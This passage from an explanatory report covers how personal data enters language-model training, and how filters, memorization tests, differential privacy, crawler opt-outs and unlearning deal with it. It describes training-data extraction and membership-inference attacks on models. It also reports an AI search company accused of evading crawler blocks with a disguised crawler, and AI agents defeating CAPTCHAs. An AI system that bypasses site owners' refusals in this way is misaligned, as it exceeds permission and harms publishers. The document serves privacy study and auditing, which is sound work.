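Someone who has only the trained model is less able to identify the person, because the name and the operation did not appear together in the training text. Pseudonymisation is therefore a useful safeguard against a chatbot answering questions about a named person. It does not make the dataset harmless, because an employee, a hacker or anyone who downloads a published copy could still work out whom a passage describes.

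### What auditors found after filtering

CommonPool's curators knew that the collection probably contained sensitive data and set their download tool to blur faces by default. In their own test, the face detector had a recall of about 91%. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 random images, and it found faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none. The auditors checked all 1,445 and confirmed 854 human faces; the others were drawings or false alarms. Across the whole collection, that rate implies between 100 and 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of the missed faces were small and hard to recognise, but some were clear.

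The résumé count came from a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million images. A keyword search produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed legible and apparently genuine résumés or cover letters. For 168 of these, the auditors found a matching person online. They estimate that the full collection holds at least 136,000 such documents, since the search used English keywords and they counted only people they could confirm. They also found credit cards, passports and driving licences.

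Filtering a dataset after publication helps only people whose data has not already spread. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a set of scanned documents that developers have widely copied as training data. The documents became public through lawsuits against tobacco companies, not through a web crawl, and they contain Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of the companies' employees, job applicants and correspondents. The auditors released a cleaned version, but the original remains available elsewhere.

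### From percentages to pages

Suppose a crawl contains 10 billion pages and 5% of them, or 500 million, hold a phone number. A filter that catches 95% of these pages would miss 25 million. At the 32% recall that OpenAI measured for phone numbers without contextual clues, it would miss 340 million. If the filter also wrongly masked something on 1% of the other 9.5 billion pages, it would damage 95 million pages.

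A random sample can put an upper limit on how much personal data is likely to remain in a filtered crawl of 10 billion pages. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 random pages and finds no phone numbers. If 3 in every 10,000 pages held one, the chance of finding none would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 in 10,000 pages, or 3 million in total, hold a phone number. The same sample would easily reveal the failures of the filter with 95% recall, because its 25 million missed pages are 0.25% of the crawl and about 25 of them should appear among the 10,000.

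A tighter limit takes much more work. To show that no more than 100,000 pages hold a phone number, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 pages without finding one, which would take one person 5,000 hours at a minute per page.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises all the personal data. An auditor who noticed only half of it would have to double the limit, to 6 million pages. Sensitive data is harder to notice than phone numbers. Minamoto and colleagues report that their two readers agreed on between 73% and 85% of the flagged texts, depending on the classifier. An auditor who relied on the developer's own filter would find almost nothing, however much personal data remained, which is why Hong and colleagues needed a second face detector.

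The sample must also include pages that the filter did not flag. Subramani et al. and Minamoto et al. checked only flagged material by hand, so their results show how much harmless text a filter would damage but not how many people's data it would miss.

### Who can check a filter

What anyone can verify depends mainly on access to the filtered dataset.

| Access | Who typically has it | What they can check |
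|---|---|---|
| Filtered dataset, published | Anyone | How much personal data remains, within the limits of a sample; whether a particular name or page is in it |
| Filtered dataset, in confidence | An auditor or a regulator | How much personal data remains, within the same limits |
| The filter, but not the dataset | Outside researchers | The filter's errors on other text |
| The developer's description | Everyone else | Which kinds of data the filter was never meant to catch |

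Most people outside the large developers are in the last row. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* says its expanded detector provides "robust anonymization". The raw Common Crawl pages are public, but without the filtered version, an outsider cannot tell what personal data the detector missed.

Publishing the dataset solves this problem but creates privacy risks for the people in it. Users have downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times. CommonPool includes the position of each detected face so that the download tool can blur it, but anyone can use the same positions to extract the faces.

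Giving an auditor confidential access avoids that exposure. The auditor could draw a random sample from a fixed copy of the filtered data, read flagged and unflagged pages, and publish the counts without examples. The developer would also have to prove that it trained the model on that copy, since the auditor cannot tell this from reading pages.

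## Testing whether a model has memorized personal data

An outsider who cannot see a developer's training data may still be able to query the model. If someone types the name of the cycling club member and the model mentions her heart surgery, the club's page probably got past the filters. Researchers look for such cases with three kinds of test. In an extraction test, they try to make the model reproduce a passage from its training data. Membership inference uses the model's behaviour to estimate whether a given text was in the training data, even if the model never repeats it. In a canary test, someone plants an invented string in the data before training and later measures how much more probability the model assigns to it than to similar strings left out of the data.

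### Extraction

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it has memorized a passage, it assigns unusually high probabilities to the passage's words when given the opening. Most tests therefore give the model the start of a training document and compare its continuation with the original.

*VaultGemma* (2025), a report on a small Google model, describes a typical memorization test run on Google's Gemma models. The researchers took about a million samples from the training data, gave each model 50 tokens from each sample and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the source. A sample counted as exactly memorized if every token matched, and as approximately memorized if no more than 10% of the tokens differed. Every Gemma model that Google had trained in the ordinary way showed some memorization, though the newer ones showed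 less. Approximate matches matter for personal data because a sentence about someone's operation can still disclose it after one word has changed.

Testers also have to rule out lucky guesses, since any model can complete "please let me know if you have any" without having seen the email it comes from. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) controls for this by comparing results on two sets of emails. The researchers tested four open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on 10,000 training-data emails from the collapsed energy company Enron and on 2,000 emails from another collection. They removed emails containing news articles from the second set because the models had probably seen those articles elsewhere on the web. The training data holds several copies of the Enron emails, so this test probably overstates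 the risk for a page that appears once.

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes similar work on more recent commercial models, which in some cases reproduced nearly a whole book. The companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers could not check whether it included the books. They argue that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation for a long, close match, and that a model can only memorize text that was in its training data.

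This argument is weaker for personal data, which is often short. A model's statement that an elderly cyclist has had heart surgery may be a guess. A correct phone number is harder to guess, but it could come from any page that lists it. The experiment shows that developers' safeguards had not eliminated memorization from commercial models, but it does not show that a model retains a news item from one small website, because popular books have many copies and quotations online.

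### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model gives the club secretary's phone number in one of every million answers to a certain question. A tester who asks the question 1,000 times has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000, or about 0.1%, of seeing the phone number. The chance rises to about 63% with a million attempts and about 95% with three million. If users of a popular chatbot asked the question a billion times, the phone number would appear about 1,000 times.

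A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate how likely it is to write a given passage, without sampling until the passage appears. The chance is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 80%, the model will produce the passage about once in 70,000 attempts. But if the tester sets the model to always output its most likely token, the passage will appear on the first attempt. Two testers could therefore report opposite results for the same model because they used different settings.

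A company that offers its model only through a chatbot usually doesn't let outsiders see the model's token probabilities or change its settings. If outsiders test such a model and find no memorized personal data, their result is therefore weak evidence that the model contains none.

A test can also miss memorized data if the tester doesn't use the right prompt. A model may reveal a club secretary's phone number only when prompted with the exact heading of the club's contact page, and nobody can try every possible prompt. The EDPB therefore tells authorities that a model's success against well-known attacks shows only that it can resist those attacks.

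### Membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic problem of determining, by querying a model, whether a given record was in its training data. One of the paper's datasets came from hospital discharges, where membership alone would reveal that a person had been a patient. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give a milder example, in which someone analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset and infers that Alex belongs to a rowing club.

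Membership in a large web crawl reveals much less about a person than membership in a training set made up only of posts from a diabetes forum, because a large crawl includes almost everyone who appears online. A person may also want to establish membership to show that a company used her data at all.

The simplest method measures how well the model predicts a text, on the assumption that it predicts its training data better than other text. But a model also predicts stock phrases well, even in text it wasn't trained on. Stronger methods therefore train many "reference" models, some with the text and some without it, and check which group the tested model resembles.

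This takes so much computing power that researchers long tried it only on small models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on text from the web. They measure success by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. On models of six sizes, trained in the usual way with one pass through the data, the test scored between 0.547 and 0.699.

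The test worked better when models were trained on the same text more than once. For one small model, halving the dataset and training on each text twice raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. A larger model trained ten times on its data reached 0.797. Long texts and texts used late in training were also easier to detect.

The researchers took the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training data for one model. Of these, 713 were training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. For the text that was easiest to extract, someone who had the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50, and would then have to identify the correct answer.

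A developer can therefore say that users may not be able to recover a text even if a test detects that the model trained on it. It also matters to data subjects that a model may still have trained on a person's page even if it never repeats it. The evidence for both points comes from models of at most a billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. Larger models were easier to attack when the dataset size stayed the same.

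### Why membership inference cannot prove training use

Suppose the club member suspects that a company trained its model on the club's news item, and a membership test indicates that it did. To persuade a regulator, she also has to show how often the test would give that result for a company that had not used the item. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that she cannot show this. She would need copies of the same model trained without the item, but outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and could not afford the computing.

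Researchers have tried to avoid the retraining, but Zhang and colleagues find problems with each attempt. One approach is to run the test on texts that appeared after the developer finished collecting data, since these cannot have been in the training set. Such texts also differ in other ways, such as mentioning later events, so the test may detect their date instead of whether the model trained on them. Another approach is to use unpublished drafts as a comparison. But publishing a text affects what other people write, so a model may have learned the content of an article it never trained on. If other cyclists discussed the member's operation on a forum, the model could have learned about it without training on the club's page.

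Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference tests often mistake a text for training data because it closely resembles a text the model was trained on. A company could demonstrate this to a judge using similar texts and so discredit an auditor's evidence.

Zhang and colleagues' argument is about proof, which a regulator does not need to open an inquiry. After a suspicious result, the regulator could reasonably ask the company for the dataset and search it for the club's page, which would show whether the page was included. The member herself cannot demand the whole dataset, and she cannot establish this from the test alone.

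### Canaries and exposure

A canary test checks whether a model has memorized a random string planted in its training data. Carlini and colleagues proposed the method, and Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After training, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to the planted number and ranks it against all other nine-digit numbers. Because the number was chosen at random, it is no more likely than any other to rank highly if the model was not trained on it, so the tester does not need to retrain the model without it.

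Exposure expresses the rank in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the canary ranks first, log₂ of its rank is zero, so its exposure is the maximum of about 29.9 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 19.9 bits. A canary that the model had not memorized at all would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

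The formula also gives an upper limit on the chance of wrongly concluding that a model memorized a string. Only one of a billion equally likely numbers can rank first, so a canary that was not in the training data ranks first by luck at most once in a billion cases. In general, such a string has at most a 1 in 2^*b* chance of reaching an exposure of *b* bits or more, which is about 1 in 1,000 for 10 bits. This holds only if the tester drew the number at random and the model had no other way to learn it.

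Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computing, so testers can compare the canary with a random sample instead. If the canary ranks above all of a million randomly chosen alternatives, testers can be 95% confident that no more than about 3,000 of the billion numbers rank above it, which corresponds to an exposure of at least 18 bits.

Developers can plant canaries, such as made-up random numbers, in their own training data and vary how often each one appears, to learn how many repetitions lead the model to memorize it. This measures how easily the model memorizes random numbers, but it doesn't show whether the model has memorized a sentence about someone's operation. Ordinary words are easier to predict, so they rank differently when sequences are ordered by the probability the model assigns them.

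A website owner can plant canaries too. The cycling club could put a random number on its news page, and a very high exposure would be strong evidence that a company had trained on that page or a copy of it. To measure exposure, the club would need the model's probabilities, which the company could provide for a short list of numbers without revealing anything valuable. A low exposure would prove little, because the model may have trained on the number only once and not memorized it, or a filter for phone numbers may have masked it before training.

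### Removing duplicates and filtering answers

Removing duplicate documents, which the EDPB lists as an extra safeguard, should reduce memorization. Hayes and colleagues found that a text's membership in the training data was much easier to detect when they showed the model each text twice, and earlier work by Carlini and colleagues linked repetition to extraction.

Removing duplicates from a dataset is a weaker safeguard if the developer then repeats documents in training. Developers often do this with their better sources. VaultGemma's training used some documents up to seven times, but documents from most sources fewer than three times. A regulator that reads only the description of the dataset would not notice the repetition.

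Duplicate removal also removes repeated documents, not repeated facts. If the secretary's phone number appears at the foot of every page of the club's site, all the pages may stay because each is different. Hundreds of articles may mention a well-known person's illness without any two sharing a paragraph.

An output filter checks the model's answer, before the user sees it, for passages that match the training data or for patterns such as phone numbers. It has the same weaknesses as a filter on the training data, and a check for exact copies will also miss paraphrases.

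Such a filter can still prevent many disclosures, and the developer can improve it without retraining the model. But the EDPB points out that it may not work against someone with direct access to the model. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run them without the filter. An outsider who questions a commercial chatbot tests the filter and the model together, so a refusal to give the secretary's number does not show whether the model has retained it.

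### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to better predict each batch of examples, and an unusual example can have a large effect on the adjustment. Differentially private training caps each example's effect and adds random noise to the batch's total. The model still learns patterns that many examples share but tends not to learn details that appear in only one.

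Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, in this way from the start, on 13 trillion tokens. Its batches averaged about 518,000 text sequences, because a large batch makes the shared patterns stand out from the noise. The developers protected all of this first stage of training because protecting only the later fine-tuning would leave in place whatever the model had already memorized. They warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

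The guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 in 10 billion. This means that including any one sequence in the training data can raise the probability of any model behaviour to at most e^2.0, or about 7.4, times what it would have been without the sequence, plus delta. Suppose a model trained without the secretary's nine-digit phone number would produce it by luck once in a billion attempts. If the number appeared in a single sequence, a model trained under this guarantee would produce it at most about 7.5 times in a billion.

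The same limit applies to membership inference. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unused sequences as training data could correctly flag at most about 7.4% of the sequences the developer used. This limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented, and no amount of testing can establish that.

The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. A sequence may contain several short documents, and a long document may fill several sequences. If the developer repeats a sequence, each copy counts separately. Someone whose data appears in two sequences has a weaker guarantee, with an epsilon of 4 and a factor of about 55. With seven sequences the factor is about 1.2 million, which is almost no protection. These are worst cases, and the real risk is probably much lower. Still, the guarantee is strong for the club member if one page mentions her operation once, but weak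 for a local politician described on many pages.

The researchers detected no memorization in VaultGemma when they ran the extraction test on a million samples. They had trained it with the older methods of Gemma 2, whose ordinary models did show some memorization. However, the privacy protection made VaultGemma less capable, and its developers compare its performance with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) adds a test of factual accuracy, which measures the share of correct statements in texts the models wrote about a range of topics. The table gives all scores as percentages.

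| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Accuracy of texts about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Accuracy of texts about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

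The loss is greatest on general knowledge, which fits how the method works, since a fact that appears in few documents looks much like a private detail. Some of the gap arises because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training method than VaultGemma.

Given these results, a company that wants a chatbot with wide factual knowledge can plausibly argue under the necessity test that differential privacy would make its product much worse. The argument is weaker for a model that sorts emails or corrects grammar. No developer has shown how much differential privacy degrades a model as large as those companies now sell, and the VaultGemma team expects better methods to narrow the gap between models trained with and without it.

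Outsiders cannot confirm the guarantee from the finished model, because its parameters do not show whether the developer capped each example's influence and added the noise. But canaries can reveal a serious mistake. Under VaultGemma's guarantee, a nine-digit number planted in one training sequence should almost never rank first, so a test in which several did would show that something had gone wrong.

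### When a model counts as anonymous

A developer has a strong reason to claim that its model contains no personal data. Under the EDPB's 2024 Opinion, the GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. People would then have no GDPR right to have anything in the model itself corrected or erased.

The Opinion treats a model as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely both that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model and that a query would return it, whether or not the user wanted it. Each likelihood must be "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025), a set of slides by two members of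 the EDPB's staff, summarises the standard as "the bar is high". Authorities may expect tougher testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

Some models can be found not to be anonymous without any test. The EDPB says that a model designed to provide personal data from its training data, for example when a user asks about a specific person, cannot be anonymous. On a natural reading, this includes a general chatbot whose developer expects it to answer questions about public figures.

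The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg took the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a large language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, which do not refer to any individual. On this view, storing a model is not processing under the GDPR, and people's rights apply to what users type in and what the system answers, but not to the model. The authority added that training must still be lawful, but that a breach at that stage does not make later use of the model unlawful.

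Hamburg describes the mechanism fairly. Google's VaultGemma report similarly says that a model does not contain a copy of its training data but can in certain cases generate it. Hamburg and the EDPB disagree about what follows. The EDPB says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that information may relate to a person even in a form that only software can read. A compressed list of patients is still personal data, although the file contains no readable names. Comparing a model to a compressed file is imperfect, because the file returns every entry, while a model returns a few passages with some probability.

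The evidence favours the EDPB's position. Carlini and colleagues recovered phone numbers from GPT-2, and commercial models have reproduced long passages of particular books. Neither would be possible if models stored only general relationships between words. The tests on Gemma also found memorization in every model Google had trained in the ordinary way. One such result refutes a claim about all language models, whereas the EDPB claims only that some models contain personal data and that authorities must examine each model.

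Hamburg's view still reasonably describes how models treat most individual pages. Hayes and colleagues could barely detect most training texts even with thousands of reference models, and they could not extract the ones they did detect. But the EDPB's test covers any data subject, so one memorized résumé is enough to make a model fail. That is severe for developers. Many models might pass a test based on the average person in a crawl, but such a test would do little for the person whose résumé was memorized.

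Developers can hardly meet this standard by testing alone, since no test covers every person and every prompt. Differential privacy comes closest to meeting it, and the Opinion lists it among the techniques that authorities should look for. VaultGemma might meet the standard for people who appear in one or two training sequences, but its formal guarantee is not enough to show that it does so for people who appear in many.

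The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, add three criteria that apply to any data. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer something specific and meaningful about them. Data is anonymous if it meets all three criteria and needs further analysis otherwise. The third criterion matters most for AI models, because a model has no separate records.

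To decide whether an inference comes from a person's data, the draft suggests tracing how the model reached it or, if that is impossible, comparing a result made with that person's data to one made without it. If only the first supports the inference, the data relates to that person. The principle is sound. Without the club's page, a model would still output that older men often have heart trouble, because that is a pattern in the population, but it probably would not name the member and her operation.

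Comparing a large language model with a version trained without one page would require a second training run. The same obstacle prevents membership inference from proving training use. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much the two versions can differ, so a developer would not need to train the second one. Without differential privacy, a developer can try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge, which is plausible for a guess about older cyclists but not for a named member's operation.

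When a developer claims that its model is anonymous, authorities should, under the Opinion, look for reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority still cannot confirm that the anonymization measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer that bases its claim on a few thousand queries that returned no personal data therefore risks a finding against it, even if nobody has extracted such data from the model.

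## Opt-outs, crawler blocks and removal from trained models

There are three ways to try to keep the posts of Clara Tan, the invented patient who wrote about her diabetes on a members' forum, out of a language model. The forum could block crawlers, she could ask a developer to exclude her posts before it collects any data, or she could object or request erasure once the model exists. The table shows who has to act in each case.

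| Refusal | Who has to act | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website blocks crawlers | Whoever runs the site, then every company with a crawler | Future visits to that site | Copies on other sites, older crawls, crawlers that ignore the block |
| The person opts out before collection | The person, then each developer she contacts | Pages on any site, including those in older crawls | Pages that the developer can't connect to her |
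| The person objects or asks for erasure after training | The person, then the developer | The stored dataset, the next model, the current model's answers | The current model's parameters, unless the developer changes them, and copies that others have downloaded |

### How robots.txt works

A robots.txt file is a short text file at a fixed address on a website. It dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, standardised the format in 2022. The cycling club's volunteers might write this:

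```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /news/
Allow: /news/races/
```

GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, should follow the group of rules under its own name and stay off the whole site. Crawlers that the robots.txt file doesn't name should follow the group marked with an asterisk. They should skip the news pages, including the one about the member's heart surgery, but they may fetch the race reports, because the rule with the longest matching path applies.

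The server enforces none of this. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI companies for access, notes that robots.txt is not access control, so the server will send the news item to any crawler that requests it. *AI.TXT*, an early IETF draft, describes a separate file that would add licensing terms, but it would still only express the site's preferences. With a CAPTCHA, the server does withhold the page until the visitor completes a task, but Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that some AI agents got past every defence they tested, CAPTCHAs included.

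A site owner also has to know which crawlers to name. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the robots.txt files behind 1.13 million captioned images from the 50 largest domains in part of a scraped dataset. Files that named the crawler "anthropic-ai" covered only 1,739 of those images, but for 97% of these, the file barred it from the entire site. That share was at least 80% for every crawler with an AI purpose. Owners who name an AI crawler therefore usually mean to refuse it, but crawlers they don't know about are subject only to the file's default rules.

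According to *terms.txt*, restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in major training datasets in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later. Among the most actively maintained sites, they covered more than a quarter. The press standards body IPTC found in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it checked blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Blocking this crawler matters more than blocking most others because many developers train on Common Crawl's copies.

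### The IETF's preference signals

The IETF has spent nearly two years developing a way for sites to refuse particular uses of their content, such as AI training, instead of listing crawlers to block. Its AI Preferences working group has adopted two drafts, according to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). One defines the uses that a site can refuse. The other specifies how to attach the refusal to a page, for example with the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt (IETF, *AI Preference Attachment*, 2025).

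Cooper reports that the group has almost settled what "AI training" means and has provisionally agreed on "search". Members still disagree about uses after training, such as a chatbot that opens a page to answer a question. Keller and Thomson (2026) warn in *AI Preference Vocabulary* that the August text of the definitions does not reflect the group's consensus.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shortcut. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes an ordinary robots.txt group that names a purpose where a crawler's name would normally stand:

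```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Existing crawlers can already read this format, which is its main advantage over the working group's own version. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to do so early that year. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* and calls the effort voluntary. Anthropic has started work but has not given a date. Until these companies honour the signal, a site still needs the old list of crawler names.

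Kelley's draft has no official standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks support from the four largest search and AI providers could make it the standard in practice. In the EU, it may also carry more weight than a voluntary promise, because companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to following machine-readable preferences.

The change could also cancel some existing opt-outs. Microsoft currently treats two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as a refusal of AI use, but Rijo reports that it will stop doing so on 1 March 2027. An unmaintained site that relies on these tags would lose its opt-out without anyone there noticing. Other opt-out systems add to the confusion. Cloudflare, which runs security services for many websites, promotes its own robots.txt line, "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no". IPTC recommends thirteen techniques to publishers,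 and a club run by volunteers is unlikely to adopt them all.

Some defenders of the open web object to opt-outs and crawler blocks in general. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argues that crawling also powers tools for finding, preserving and analysing public information. The auditors who found passports and résumés in CommonPool also relied on automated downloads. This objection is stronger against blocking every bot than against a signal that covers only AI training, because a site using that signal could refuse training and still admit archives and researchers.

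### Why a site's choice is not its users' choice

Whoever runs the server controls all these signals. An April version of the definitions, IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), states that a preference in robots.txt implies only that the server is its source. A developer therefore can't infer from it what a page's author wants, let alone what someone described on the page wants.

A site's crawler settings may not match an author's wishes. Tan's forum might allow crawlers although she objects, or a platform might block them so that it can sell its users' posts under licence. Fayolle and colleagues note that artists, hobbyists and beginners often don't know about robots.txt or use a hosting company that doesn't let them change it. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because many creators don't control the websites where their work appears, and other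 people quote and repost it. If another member copied Tan's post to an open blog, the blog's robots.txt would apply to the copy.

### Which crawlers obey

Whether a bot obeys robots.txt depends largely on why it is visiting. A training crawler collects pages for a dataset, while a fetcher opens a particular page because a chatbot's user has just asked about it. Fayolle and colleagues cite tests by Liu and colleagues in which large companies' training crawlers generally respected robots.txt, but several applications built on language models did not always do so. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because of spoofing, in which a scraper presents itself under another bot's name.

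Kim and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2025, varying the robots.txt rules on their own institution's websites and tracking 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots complied less when the rules were stricter, so a site that forbids all crawling may get less compliance than one that asks bots to slow down. Some types of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely requested the file.

Commercial figures cover more traffic but are harder to interpret. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3%. PPC Land (2026) cites TollBit's finding that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents reached disallowed addresses on European sites in the first half of 2026. The two figures do not form a trend because the first is a share of requests by all AI bots and the second is a share of agents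 of a single type. Neither measures how often training crawlers bypass robots.txt. TollBit sells bot monitoring and content licensing, so it gains when publishers worry about bots.

Companies and publishers disagree about whether fetchers, the programs that open pages when users ask for them, must follow robots.txt. PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed its commitment to follow the file for its fetcher, ChatGPT-User. The argument for exempting fetchers is that they act for a reader, much like a browser. A publisher can answer that a browser displays the page with its advertisements, while the chatbot may summarise the text and leave the reader no reason to visit.

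In August 2025, Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking, accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading blocks. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and whose robots.txt files refused all bots. It then asked Perplexity about them and got detailed answers. Cloudflare also said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, a crawler disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser appeared. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant opening a page at a user's request is not a crawler. Misattributed traffic may explain some of the millions of daily requests that Cloudflare counted, but it doesn't explain the answers about unlisted websites. Page visits requested by users might explain those answers, if one accepts that robots.txt doesn't cover such visits. Cloudflare's test concerned live answers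 and did not show that Perplexity had trained a model on the pages.

### One person's opt-out, step by step

The EDPB suggests that developers keep a list where people can object to the collection of their data, if possible before collection starts, by giving information that identifies them on particular websites. For example, someone could submit her name, her forum username and links to posts.

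The developer can easily skip the three links because they are exact addresses. But if Tan wants every page about her left out, the developer has to search for her name. If 2,000 pages in a crawl of 10 billion contain "Clara Tan" and 40 of them are about her, deleting all 2,000 would remove 1,960 pages about other people, perhaps including a novelist who wants chatbots to know her books. The search would also miss pages that call the patient "Ms Tan" or give only her username.

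To tell the Clara Tans apart, the developer needs more details, such as a town, an employer or a year of birth. Tan may have to reveal more about herself than the pages do. The developer should also verify her identity, or anyone could have pages about someone else removed. EU law doesn't require a developer to gather this information itself. The EDPB explains that if the processing doesn't require the developer to identify people, it need not comply with rights such as access and erasure until the person supplies details that identify her. This exemption doesn't cover the right to object, but a developer still can't act on an objection without knowing which pages to remove.

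The developer must then keep a record of Tan's request for as long as it trains models, because the next crawl may collect the same pages again. That leaves it with a list of people who asked it not to hold their data, and Tan's entry connects her name with a diabetes forum. The developer could store each entry as a hash, a code calculated from the text that nobody can simply turn back into the original. This works quite well for web addresses, which can be matched exactly, but poorly for names. A different spelling produces a different code, and someone who steals the list can calculate the codes of common names and look for matches.

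Older crawls also make opt-outs hard to apply. Olmo 3's developers drew on 104 Common Crawl releases, and a page may appear in many of them, sometimes under an address that no longer exists. Other organisations may have filtered and republished the same text. The developer therefore has to check all the data it holds against the opt-out list before each training run. If 100,000 people opted out and each name matched 2,000 pages, the developer would have to judge up to 200 million pages. Only software could do that, and it would make the same kinds of errors as existing detectors of personal data.

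Tan would have to repeat the request with every developer, including those she has never heard of. The EDPB calls it good practice to publish a searchable list of scraped page addresses with collection dates, which would at least let her look up the forum. A shared register run by a public body would let her make a single request, but it would also hold every objector's details in one place. Companies that train on their own users' posts, as Meta does, can handle objections more easily because an account already identifies the person.

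### Retraining, unlearning and output filters

If Tan learns about the training only when a chatbot mentions her diabetes, the developer can still delete her post from its stored dataset, but this doesn't change the model. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the post, though that model may still learn the same information from other copies. Developers won't repeat an entire training run for one person. In 2019 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that needs less retraining. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With 20 parts, removing one record means retraining on 5% of the data. But each model then learns from only 5% of the data, which is a serious drawback for a language model. More realistically, the developer leaves the post out of its next model while the old one stays in use.

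Unlearning tries to reach the same result by adjusting the finished model. A common method continues training with the aim of making this quantity as small as possible:

*L*(kept text) − *λ* × *L*(text to forget)

Here *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text. Ordinary training reduces it. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting Tan's post, while the first term preserves its performance on everything else. If the developer sets *λ* too small, the model may still reproduce the post, and if *λ* is too large, the model may also get worse at answering questions about diabetes. The developer needs the post for this process, so it must keep a copy until the process is finished.

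The 2024 paper *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* suggests that unlearning often hides information instead of removing it. It tested unlearned models before and after quantization, a routine form of compression that stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general ability retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after compression to four bits per parameter. Those methods change the parameters only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change.

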